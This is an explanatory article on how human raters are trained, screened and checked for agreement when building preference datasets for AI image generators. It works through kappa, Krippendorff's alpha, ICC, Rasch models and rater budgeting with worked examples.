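If two raters each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If the second rater instead copies the first, they agree on every image, but their shared answer is still right only 80% of the time because the second rater adds no evidence.

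Negotiating a score is less extreme than copying one, and two raters may together spot a fault that one of them missed. But the more senior or stubborn rater may also prevail, and their recorded scores will match either way. Calibrated raters are never fully independent, because they have learned from the same examples and will share any mistakes in them. Working separately at least keeps one rater's mistake on a particular image from spreading to the others.

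In many projects, raters don't score independently, though this is easy to miss. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI-generated robot videos with human scores. For the test videos, one rater wrote scores and reasons, a second reviewed both, and an expert decided between the two raters. For the larger training set, three AI models proposed scores and people corrected the average. Both methods may give good labels at a reasonable cost. But a person who leaves a proposed 4 unchanged might have chosen 3 on a blank form, so agreement with the proposal isn't a second independent rating.

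Revision can also improve answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people answered text questions and then revised their own or other people's answers. On a task with film ratings from 1 to 10, Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose from 0.819 to 0.892. The paper links the rise to real gains from revision, so it shouldn't be dismissed as conformity. However, the 0.892 doesn't measure how well the raters would agree if they worked alone.

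A developer can measure agreement and still settle disputes by saving each rater's answers before anyone discusses them. *SVGFaith* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between computer-drawn graphics, calculated agreement from the three raters' individual votes and settled the disputed pairs afterwards. When a hard case comes up during live work, a rater can ask the developer about the rule, and the developer can send the ruling to everyone and have them recheck earlier images that it affects. If the rater asked another rater for the score instead, their scores would no longer be independent.

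### What goes wrong with raters

A misread criterion is usually easy to spot because one rater disagrees with the rest on that criterion, and only for certain pictures. For example, a rater who marks down every six-armed goddess for anatomy has probably forgotten that the prompt takes priority over normal anatomy. Feedback on a few examples should correct the misreading.

Severity is a tendency to score everything low, and leniency is the opposite. Both come partly from how people settle doubtful cases. *InsightChain* (2026), which had people score AI-written data analyses and charts from 1 to 10, told raters torn between two neighbouring scores to choose the lower one. A rule like this makes everyone a little more severe, but by a similar amount if everyone follows it.

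Some raters avoid the ends of a 1-to-5 scale and give nearly everything a 3, a habit known as central tendency. The scores then barely separate good pictures from poor ones. Anchor pictures for 1 and 5 help because they show raters that real pictures deserve those scores. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* required a written reason for every 0 and every 3 on its 0-to-3 scale. That should discourage careless extreme scores, but it also makes the middle scores quicker to give, so tired raters may choose them more often.

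A halo effect occurs when one impression affects a rater's scores on several criteria. For example, a rater who likes an image's warm light may also score the hands and lettering too high. The *InsightChain* handbook warned raters against this, noting that a 9 for the rigour of a hypothesis and a 3 for visual quality can be valid together. Ma and colleagues went further and hid the task instruction while raters judged whether a video was physically realistic, so a robot that picked up the wrong object could still get full marks for moving it properly.

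Raters can't always score criteria separately. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) measured how well generated images show people with disabilities the way their communities want to be shown. A chosen representative of each community rated the images. In early trials, these raters couldn't score representation consistently when the image quality was poor. The researchers therefore settled on a single overall score, which doesn't distinguish poor representation from poor image quality.

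When comparing two images, a rater may also favour the one on the left. Randomising the sides keeps this position bias from helping one generator over another, but some individual labels will still be wrong. Showing a few pairs twice with the sides swapped reveals the bias, because a rater who picks the left side both times has chosen a different image each time.

Tired raters miss things, and this does more harm if they all tire on the same images, because their mistakes then coincide. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* therefore gave each rater the recordings in a different random order. The *InsightChain* handbook estimated that 300 analyses would take 10 to 13 hours and divided the work into three or four batches, with breaks to reduce drift.

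Drift is a gradual change in how a rater applies the standard. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, one rater scored some of the pictures again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.54, and most changes were limited to one point. In several cases the rater lowered the score after noticing a problem they had missed the first time, such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The researchers plausibly interpret this as growing skill, but a reward model trained on both rounds would still be given two different labels for the same picture. Repeating some gold items at intervals shows when a rater's standard has changed, and the developer can then recalibrate the rater or have the older images scored again.

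### Correcting for severity

In this invented example, raters A and B score the same four images from 1 to 5.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Rater B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A minus A's mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| B minus B's mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The two raters never give the same score, so their exact agreement is zero. But both put the images in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, and they differ only in that B scores each image one point lower. Subtracting each rater's mean removes this difference completely.

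Whether this severity gap matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. If both raters score every image, the averages are 3.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 1.5, and the order stays the same. If only one rater scores each image and the developer pools the scores, the order can change. For example, if B scores image 1 and A scores image 2, both images get a 3, although each rater would have scored image 1 higher. With a severity gap of two points, image 2 would have scored higher.

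Pairwise choices remove this problem as long as the same rater judges both images in a pair. A gives images 1 and 2 scores of 4 and 3, and B gives them 3 and 2, but both prefer image 1, so the stored preference pair is the same. B's severity lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect the choice, just as adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the developer derives choices from scores instead of asking raters directly, B's severity can still hide differences between bad images, because B already gives image 4 the lowest score, 1, and can't score a worse image lower.

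Subtracting each rater's mean score is safe only when the raters have seen comparable images. If rater A has scored a strong generator's images and rater B a weak one's, subtraction will make the generators look equally good. To tell whether low scores come from a severe rater or poor images, the developer needs some images that both raters have scored.

The many-facet Rasch model does this for a whole panel at once. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, developed the original model for tests, where a person's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a right answer. John Michael Linacre added raters in 1989. For images, the model can be written as

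$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = B - D - C - F_k$$

Here $B$ is the quality of the image, $D$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $C$ is the rater's severity, and $F_k$ is how hard it is to move up from score $k-1$ to score $k$. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives score $k$ rather than $k-1$.

If an image has $B = 2$, the criterion has $D = 0.5$ and the step from 3 to 4 has $F_4 = 0.5$, the right side is 1 for a rater of average severity ($C = 0$). The odds of a 4 against a 3 are $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, so a rater who gives one of those two scores gives the 4 about 73% of the time. For a severe rater with $C = 1$, the odds are even. For a lenient rater with $C = -1$, they are about 7.4 to 1, which raises the chance of a 4 to about 88%. A fitting program starts from the scores raters gave and finds the values of $B$, $D$, $C$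 and $F_k$ that best fit them. The developer can then use $B$ as a measure of the image's quality, adjusted for the raters' severity.

The raters don't all have to score the same images, but their images must overlap enough to link every rater to the others. If rater A shares some images with rater B, and B shares some with rater C, the model can compare A with C through B. If two groups of raters have no link, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether one group was more severe or had worse images.

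The fitted model also predicts each rater's scores. A rater whose actual scores are often far from the predictions may be careless or may have misread a criterion. A rater whose scores are too predictable may be giving everything a 3. In its basic form, however, the model assumes that a rater is equally severe about every picture and every criterion throughout the project. It needs an extra term to account for a rater who is harsh only about hands, and a rater who loves film grain when the others dislike it will just look erratic.

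### Screening out erratic raters

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards, publishes Recommendation BT.500, a standard for tests in which people rate television pictures. One of its methods for screening raters is to check for people whose scores scatter too widely.

For each picture, the tester calculates the mean and standard deviation of everyone's scores. The tester also calculates the kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If it lies between 2 and 4, the scores are close enough to a normal distribution, and a score counts as extreme when it is at least two standard deviations from the mean. Otherwise the limit is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, standard deviations. Let $P$ be the number of a rater's extremely high scores, $Q$ the number of extremely low ones and $N$ the number of scores the rater gave.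 The tester rejects the rater if both of these hold:

$$\frac{P+Q}{N} > 0.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}\right| < 0.3$$

The first condition finds raters with too many extreme scores. The second requires those scores to fall in both directions. Over 100 pictures, a rater with 5 extremely high scores and 4 extremely low ones has 9% extremes and a ratio of (5 − 4)/9 = 0.11, and is removed. A rater with 30 extremely low scores and no high ones has a ratio of 1 and is kept. This makes sense because a tester can correct a constant shift by subtracting it, but can't correct erratic scores that way.

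The standard limits the method to small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20 people, and allows only one pass. Each rejection shrinks the standard deviations, so repeated screening could keep removing people who merely differ from the rest.

The method also fails for very small panels. The rater's own score is included in the calculation, so an outlier shifts the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation. With five raters, even one who disagrees with four identical scores is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. The method could never reject anyone in a dataset with three raters per image, such as RichHF-18K, where gold items or a Rasch model would be more useful. *TIQA* had 50 raters per image and used a simpler method. It dropped the five highest and five lowest scores and averaged the other 40, which protects the average from outliers without deciding which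 raters are bad.

### How much calibration helps

Few studies of still images report rater agreement both before and after calibration. Tan and colleagues reported agreement after nine rounds but not after the first, so nobody can tell how much the meetings improved it. The closest good example is for AI-generated video, where Ma and colleagues had 20 raters complete four practice rounds, each drawing on 100 videos, with reviewers giving feedback on disagreements. The raters used a scale of 1 to 5 to score physical realism and how well each video matched its instruction.

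| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average difference | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The improvement is large, but most of it came in the last round. A developer looking only at exact agreement after round 3 might have concluded that training had stopped working. The study had no group that practised without feedback, so practice alone could explain part of the gain, as could easier videos in round 4. *Human Preference Score v2* found that raters agreed less when they compared generators of similar quality, which shows that agreement depends on the material. Even after four rounds, two raters gave different scores almost half the time.

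More agreement among raters could also mean that they have drifted in the same direction, so it helps to compare their ratings with a gold set of reference answers. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) did this for seven people who reviewed text from language models, with about 400 items in each of two rounds. Six moved closer to the reference answers, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points, and their average agreement rose from 74.2% to 78.8%. The seventh slipped by 0.9 points and had the lowest overall agreement, so the researchers dropped that reviewer. This raised the panel's second-round average by 1.4 points without any reviewer improving.

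*SIQA* (2026), a dataset of scientific images, also selected its raters. Its 17 raters had to pass a test on 30 images, and only those whose scores best matched the reference went on to rate the training images. High agreement in such a project may come as much from choosing people who already judge images alike as from teaching them to.

Raters who agree in a pilot can still disagree later. In Bi, Zhang and colleagues' *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 raters scored AI-written explanations of school science problems, illustrated with diagrams. They first saw a good and a bad example for each of seven criteria, discussed borderline cases, and scored five practice explanations. Alpha on these passed 0.60, and any rater who fell too far from the group got extra feedback. The raters then scored 30 new explanations separately. Alpha was 0.84 for the logic of the explanation and 0.80 for whether the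 diagrams matched the problem, but only 0.32 for layout and 0.30 for visual consistency between diagrams.

The training had stressed those last two criteria most because they had proved the most subjective. Bi and colleagues suspect that the rubric defined them poorly. The pilot may also have been too small to reveal the problem. If the 0.60 was a single figure for all seven criteria, strong agreement on logic could have hidden weak agreement on layout. A separate threshold for each criterion, tested on more than five items, would have been stricter.

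*SVGFaith* had a similar result with pairs of images. Its three raters labelled demonstration pairs together until their judgements matched the prepared answers. These pairs included a clear win, a tie, and a plain but correct drawing against an ornate one that ignored the prompt. On the 2,000 real pairs, two raters working separately agreed 71.2% of the time, and all three agreed on 58.6%. Labelling the examples together does not show that each rater can reach the right answer alone.

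ImageReward's figures suggest a limit to what training can achieve. After the entry test and training, its raters agreed with one another on 65.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers, who had set the standard, agreed with one another on only 71.2%, so most of them would have failed a test that required 80% agreement with one researcher.

None of these projects compared trained raters with a similar untrained group. The hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues comes close, since agreement was far higher in the group with detailed guidelines, but it did not test practice or feedback. Other fields have studied the question for longer. In a 1994 review of experiments on workplace appraisals, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt found that teaching raters a shared standard, with examples of good and poor performance, improved accuracy most. This is close to training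 with anchors, though rating a colleague's work is a different task from rating an image.

In a 1998 study of essay marking, Sara Weigle used a many-facet Rasch model to examine how training changed raters. Sixteen raters, half of them new, marked essays before and after training. Before training, the new raters were more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap and made most raters more consistent, but clear differences in severity remained. If image raters behave the same way, a developer who pools scores will need to correct for these differences even after good training, while one who collects pairwise choices can mostly ignore them.

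## How agreement between raters is measured

Raw agreement is the simplest measure of whether trained raters judge alike. It is the share of images on which two raters give the same verdict, and ImageReward's 65.3% is an example. However, raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who choose between images by tossing coins will agree about half the time, and two who answer "no defect" to every image without looking will agree every time.

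### Two sets of 100 images

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two raters get beyond the agreement that luck would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose raters A and B check two sets of 100 images for an anatomical defect.

| | First set | Second set |
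|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20 | 2 |
| Both say no | 60 | 88 |
| Only A says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only B says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.23 |

In the first set, each rater reports a defect in 30 images. If they had assigned those answers at random, both would say yes on 9% of images (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no on 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58%. Their actual agreement is 22 points higher. Perfect agreement would be 42 points higher, so kappa is 22 divided by 42, or 0.52. In the second set, each rater reports a defect in only 7 images, so chance alone would produce 87% agreement. Their actual agreement is 3 points higher, out of a possible 13, so kappa is 0.23.

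Raw agreement rose because most images in the second set looked fine to both raters. Kappa fell because two raters who rarely report defects will agree on most images by chance. The raters also agreed less often about defects. When A reported a defect, B reported it too in 20 of 30 cases in the first set, but in only 2 of 7 in the second. For a developer who wants to teach a generator about hands, those cases matter more than the 88 images that both raters passed.

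Kappa depends on how common defects are, so a lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean worse raters. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of real defects, wrongly report 5% of sound images, and make their mistakes independently. If 30% of the images are defective, they agree on 84% of images and kappa is 0.59. If only 5% are defective, they agree on 89% and kappa is 0.33. Kappa is also unstable when defects are rare. If the raters in the second set had both reported 4 of the same images instead of 2, still with 7 reports each, kappa would have been 0.54. Publishing the four counts along with kappa helps, as does including plenty of defective images when testing raters.

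Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually on a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The raters in the last paragraph have "moderate" agreement on one set of images and "fair" agreement on the other. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), in which people chose the image that better matched a description, reports an average kappa of 0.68 and describes most pairs of raters as "moderate-to-substantial". The range across individual pairs, 0.41 to 0.87, is more informative than the label. An average of 0.68 may be high enough if the developer will average five raters, but too low if each label comes from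 one.

### More raters, and scores on a scale

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each image. If two of three raters say yes and the third says no, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the image's agreement is one-third. Every image needs the same number of raters, but they don't have to be the same people.

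Both kappas, in their basic form, treat verdicts as unordered categories. That suits yes/no questions and choices between two images, but on a scale from 1 to 5 it means that scores of 4 and 5 count as the same level of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily. With the common squared weights, a one-point difference on a five-point scale counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-point difference. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and Fleiss' kappa was lower than a measure that gives partial credit for neighbouring scores.

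Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same image, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores picked from anywhere in the data. The developer chooses how to measure the distance between two scores, so alpha works for categories, ranks and numbers. It also works with any number of raters and handles missing scores, which makes it convenient when each rater has seen only some of the images.

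The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It splits the variation in the scores by source:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between images}}{\text{variance between images} + \text{variance from raters and error}}$$

An ICC of 0.75 means that three-quarters of the variation comes from real differences between the images, as the raters see them.

The choice of statistic can change the result completely. In the earlier example of severity, rater A gave four images 4, 3, 5 and 2, and rater B gave them 3, 2, 4 and 1. The same eight scores produce all of these figures:

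| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.71 |
| ICC for one rater, counting severity as error | 0.77 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |

Kappa is negative because the raters never match, which is worse than chance. Alpha and the ICC are fairly high because a one-point gap is small compared with the differences between the images. The correlation is perfect because it ignores how severely each rater scores.

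Correlation doesn't measure agreement, because it ignores differences in raters' average scores. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of ratings for emotionally expressive AI output, corrects this mistake in its first draft. The correlations between three raters' scores were 0.17 to 0.18, which the draft called low but positive agreement. But the raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and alpha was only 0.014, barely better than chance. For one pair of raters, the correlation was 0.17 and alpha was −0.11.

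| Statistic | Raters | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two or more | Any categories, reported beside a chance-corrected figure |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Yes/no answers and choices; grades if weighted |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number for each image | Yes/no answers and choices |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps | Categories, ranks or scores |
| ICC | Two or more | Numerical scores, especially ones the developer will average |

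An ICC can describe one rater or the average of several, and the ICC for the average is always higher if raters agree at all. In *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026), six people scored 180 images and the ICC for their average was 0.86, which implies about 0.50 for one of them alone. The 0.50 is the relevant figure for a developer who plans to buy one rating per image. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), where three experts rated chatbot replies, reports both kinds of ICC. Its pooled ICC for a single expert was 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation came from the experts and from error.

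### Seven attributes of the same images

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked people to judge the same pairs of images on seven attributes: aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition (where things are and how many there are), object adherence (whether the requested objects are there), style and overall quality. They wanted to see how ratings of the individual attributes relate to ratings of overall quality.

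The images came from 14 openly available generators, though the appendix lists 15. More than 40 AI researchers rated around 30 images each. For every attribute, they chose one of five answers, from image 1 being significantly better to image 2 being significantly better, or marked the attribute "not relevant". The instructions were meant to keep the attributes separate; for example, a deformed object counted under anatomy, not artifacts.

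The overall verdict correlated strongly with aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition and style, but not with object adherence. The researchers suggest that people may care relatively little whether the requested objects are present. That would be surprising, since matching the prompt had by far the largest weight in VisionReward's formula. Another explanation is that both images usually contained the objects. Raters would then have marked most pairs as equal on that attribute, leaving nothing to correlate with the overall verdict. The strong correlations may also be inflated by a halo effect, since raters answered all seven questions about a pair on one screen and one answer could have influenced the others.

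Krippendorff's alpha needs at least two ratings of the same item, but each pair of images had only one rater. The researchers therefore treated each generator as an item and compared all the ratings involving its images. They report that alpha was well above 0 for every attribute, but lower for style and artifacts than for the rest. They attribute the lower values to raters often choosing "not relevant".

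These alphas are evidence that people could tell the generators apart, but they don't show how often two people would give the same verdict on the same images. If one generator is so weak that it loses almost every comparison, its ratings will be similar and alpha will be positive, even if two people shown the same close pair from better generators would disagree half the time. Conversely, a generator that draws landscapes well and hands badly will get very mixed ratings even from raters who agree perfectly.

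In a second check, which is closer to that, the team had college students rate part of the dataset and compared their answers with the researchers'. Depending on the attribute, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.88 and Cohen's kappa was 0.34 to 0.70. If the kappa was unweighted, the gap between the two measures makes sense, because a student who answers "slightly better" where a researcher answered "significantly better" lowers kappa but hardly affects the correlation. Such differences matter little if the developer stores only which image won. Still, the kappa of 0.34 for at least one attribute is low. The paper describes the whole range as "significant agreement", which means only that the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

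The third check compared the generators' overall ratings with those on ImgSys, a larger public voting site, and the correlation was 0.87. This is weaker evidence of agreement on individual pairs, because two groups can rank generators similarly while disagreeing about many of the pictures.

### Why agreement depends on the images

The Bradley-Terry formula from the first section shows how agreement can fall when raters are no worse. Suppose that each rater's choice is an independent draw with the probability the formula gives. Two raters agree when both pick the first image or both pick the second:

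| Reward gap between the images | Chance of picking the better one | Two raters agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The kappas assume that the better image is equally likely to be on either side. As generators improve, fewer pairs contain one good image and one obviously broken one, so a panel's agreement can fall to a lower row of this table even if the raters, the rubric and the care they take stay the same.

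Several studies suggest that raters agree more when the options clearly differ. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people chose which of two captions better fitted an image. The difference was often large, and the raters agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three people compared sets of pictures from two generators. The researchers examined some of the prompts on which nobody agreed and found that both generators had produced relevant pictures. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two raters compared images drawn by language models and tended to call a tie when an AI judge gave both images similar scores.

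The clearest test of whether raters agree less when systems are similar in quality comes from text. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank research reports by six AI systems, several of them similar in quality. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 55% of the time, under a strict rule that counted a tie against a win as disagreement. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers kept only three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak. The raters were the same, so the mix of systems accounts for the rise. For images, *Human Preference Score v2* had already reported lower agreement among raters when generators were similar in quality.

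Some prompts can also make images harder to rate. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 people checked statements about 600 generated images, with three people per image. For statements that something should be present, Fleiss' kappa was 0.73 and all three raters agreed 88% of the time. For statements that something should be absent, kappa was 0.60 and all three agreed 70% of the time.

When agreement falls, repeated gold items can help show whether the raters or the images have changed. If raters agree on those items as often as before, the new image pairs are probably harder to judge.

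Raters sometimes disagree because the rubric is unclear. In *TempViz* (2026), two raters had an average kappa of 0.78 across three questions but only 0.5 on image quality. One rated only visibly distorted images as poor, while the other also marked down any image that wasn't photorealistic. Easier images would have raised their agreement without resolving this difference in standards.

### Changing the question

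Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, kept the same raters and generators but changed the rating method. Six professional raters judged pictures that three generators had made from 30 prompts per question type. Alpha was 0.39 when the raters scored visible artifacts from 1 to 5, and 0.82 when they painted over the faulty areas and the share of the picture painted became the score.

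For lettering, a yes/no question about whether the text was right gave an alpha of 0.63, because raters disagreed over small errors. A score from 1 to 5 gave 0.81, and marking each word right or wrong gave 0.89. For landmarks, artistic styles and named characters, raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing them three reference pictures cut that to 2.5% and raised alpha from 0.47 to 0.57. Having them grade the similarity instead of answering yes or no raised alpha to 0.64.

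The result for artifacts is probably weaker than it looks. The team also counted extreme disagreements, where the highest and lowest scores were at least 40% of the scale apart, and these fell from 62% of images to none. But if the scale for painted areas runs from none of the picture to all of it, two raters' marked areas would have to differ by at least 40% of the picture to count as an extreme disagreement. In the team's later test of four generators, the average marked area was about half a percent of the picture or less. The rise in alpha is better evidence, though its margin of error was wide, from 0.56 to 0.89.

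Asking raters to choose between images instead of scoring them can also improve agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people judged the aesthetics of images both ways, and their rankings were closer to the group's when they compared pairs. They used the scoring scale very differently, with one rater giving a 1 or a 5 to only 10% of images and another to 81%. Allowing ties in the comparisons had a drawback, since the raters who chose them most often agreed least with the group.

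### How many raters each image needs

If a developer can afford 1,000 ratings, they could cover 1,000 images once or 100 images ten times. When the purpose is a dependable average score, an old result called the Spearman–Brown formula gives an answer. If one rater's reliability is $\rho_1$, measured for instance by the ICC, then the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

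*PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, used this formula to plan its ratings. In an earlier collection of drawings, one person's creativity rating had a reliability of 0.39. Averaging the ratings of eight people raises that to 0.84, and five people are enough to reach 0.75. If a single rater's reliability were 0.60, two people would be enough to reach 0.75. The formula only holds if raters make different errors that cancel out, because averaging does not remove an error they all share.

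*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated a different problem, that of comparing two models. The simulator generates items and a spread of human answers for each one. Model A's answers come from that same spread, while model B's are mixed with noise, so A is better by design. The study checked whether a test with $N$ items and $K$ answers per item could detect this, using budgets from 100 to 50,000 answers and values of $K$ from 1 to 500. A test counted as successful if two equally good models would show a difference as large as the one observed no more than 5% of the time by chance.

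The simulator was fitted to five sets of real ratings, all of text. The table gives the smallest successful budget with 30% noise, and the number of answers per item that worked best within that budget.

| Ratings of | Matching the majority vote | Matching the full spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 answers, 1 per item | 1,000 answers, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 answers, 1 per item | 500 answers, 80 per item |
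| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 answers, 2 per item | 1,000 answers, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 answers, 1 per item | 250 answers, 40 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 answers, 100 per item | 250 answers, 240 per item |

The best number of raters per item depends mainly on what the developer wants to measure. To test whether a model matches the majority vote, one or two raters were usually best, and the money was better spent on more items. To test whether it reproduces the range of human opinion, the best number was always well above ten. Two of the researchers warned in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) that the customary one to five raters are often too few.

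Some of this follows from the simulator's design. The models also give $K$ answers per item, and the test takes their majority. With many answers, even the noisy model's majority tends to be right, so it catches up with the better model, which helps explain why extra answers didn't improve the majority-vote test. In the last row of the table, a total of 250 answers at 240 per item covers only one tweet. One tweet was enough because the simulated tweets in that set all get nearly the same mix of answers. Prompts for an image generator vary far more, so a single prompt isn't enough to judge a generator. The researchers acknowledge that they had not collected real ratings to check their results. They also found that, for both measures in the table, the estimated difference between the models was most precise with ten or fewer answers per item.

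The first study treated every answer as independent, but a rater who is harsh about one image is probably harsh about the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real raters along with their habits. For a set of toxic comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the budget needed for the majority-vote test rose from 500 to 2,500. For another set, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on some measures. A large dataset is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests if only a few people rated it.

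The earlier *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more repeatable rankings of AI systems than rating half as many twice. This seems to conflict with the later simulations, but a ranking is closer to the majority-vote case, where those simulations also favoured more items. The study also compared only one rating per document with two.

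Image projects need fewer raters when the question is precise. Eldesokey and colleagues found that agreement stabilized with four to five raters under their improved questions, while scores from 1 to 5 for artifacts were still unstable with six. A developer can also spend more on images whose first ratings disagree, where another opinion is most likely to change the result. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a set of 40,000 generated images, started with three ratings per image and added three more where the scores differed by two points or more.

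### Agreeing and being wrong

Every statistic in this section concerns reliability, which is getting the same answer again, rather than validity, which is measuring what one meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* sets a stricter requirement for validity, that the quality must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in the scores. If all the raters give higher anatomy marks to pictures with warm light, their scores will agree well even though the light is causing the differences in the scores.

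If 10 of the 88 pictures that both raters passed in the second set of 100 images show a sixth finger half hidden behind a mug, agreement is still 90% and kappa is still 0.23, because the ratings haven't changed. Adding a third rater who also overlooks partly hidden hands would make the panel look more dependable, even though it would still miss these errors.

A change that improves reliability can reduce validity. Having raters paint over artifacts gave a much higher alpha than having them score the artifacts, but painting measures only the area of a fault. A sixth finger may ruin a picture despite covering far less of it than a faint smear across the sky, which may bother nobody. A generator trained on painted area alone would learn to avoid the smear more than the finger.

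Checking validity requires a correct answer that doesn't come from the raters. For anatomy, Parthasarathy and colleagues created one by rendering human bodies from a 3D model, half of them with joints set in impossible positions. A human evaluator told the possible bodies from the impossible ones 78% of the time. On a similar test of whether objects were above, below or beside each other, the evaluator was right 99% of the time. The team had no such known answer for aesthetics, so they used another AI model's scores as the reference. The evaluator's correlation of 0.67 with those scores therefore measures agreement rather than validity.

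## How agreement rules shape a preference dataset

Even well-trained raters will disagree about some pairs of images, and the developer has to decide what to do with those pairs. The developer can keep every vote, store only the majority's choice, or discard any pair on which too many raters disagreed. This decision changes what a reward model can learn from the same raters and images.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe HPDv3, a large dataset that combines several such rules. They used it to train a reward model, also called HPSv3. HPDv3 has 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons, each between two images for the same prompt. It extends HPDv2, the dataset behind *Human Preference Score v2*, with images from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs. An AI model captioned the photographs and the generators made images from the captions, so some pairs contain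 a photograph and a generated version of it.

### An entry test based on artists' choices

Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs and reached what the paper calls 80% convergence. Candidates then had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs correctly, drawn at random from those 600. The correct answer was presumably the image that most of the artists chose. If a candidate has the same probability $p$ of being right on every pair, the chance of passing is

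$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

| Candidate's true accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

Nearly everyone who guesses fails the test. It is much worse at separating mediocre raters from good ones, since about a quarter of candidates who are right 70% of the time pass and more than a third of those who are right 80% of the time fail. If the team allowed three attempts with fresh pairs, a candidate with 70% accuracy would have a 56% chance of passing.

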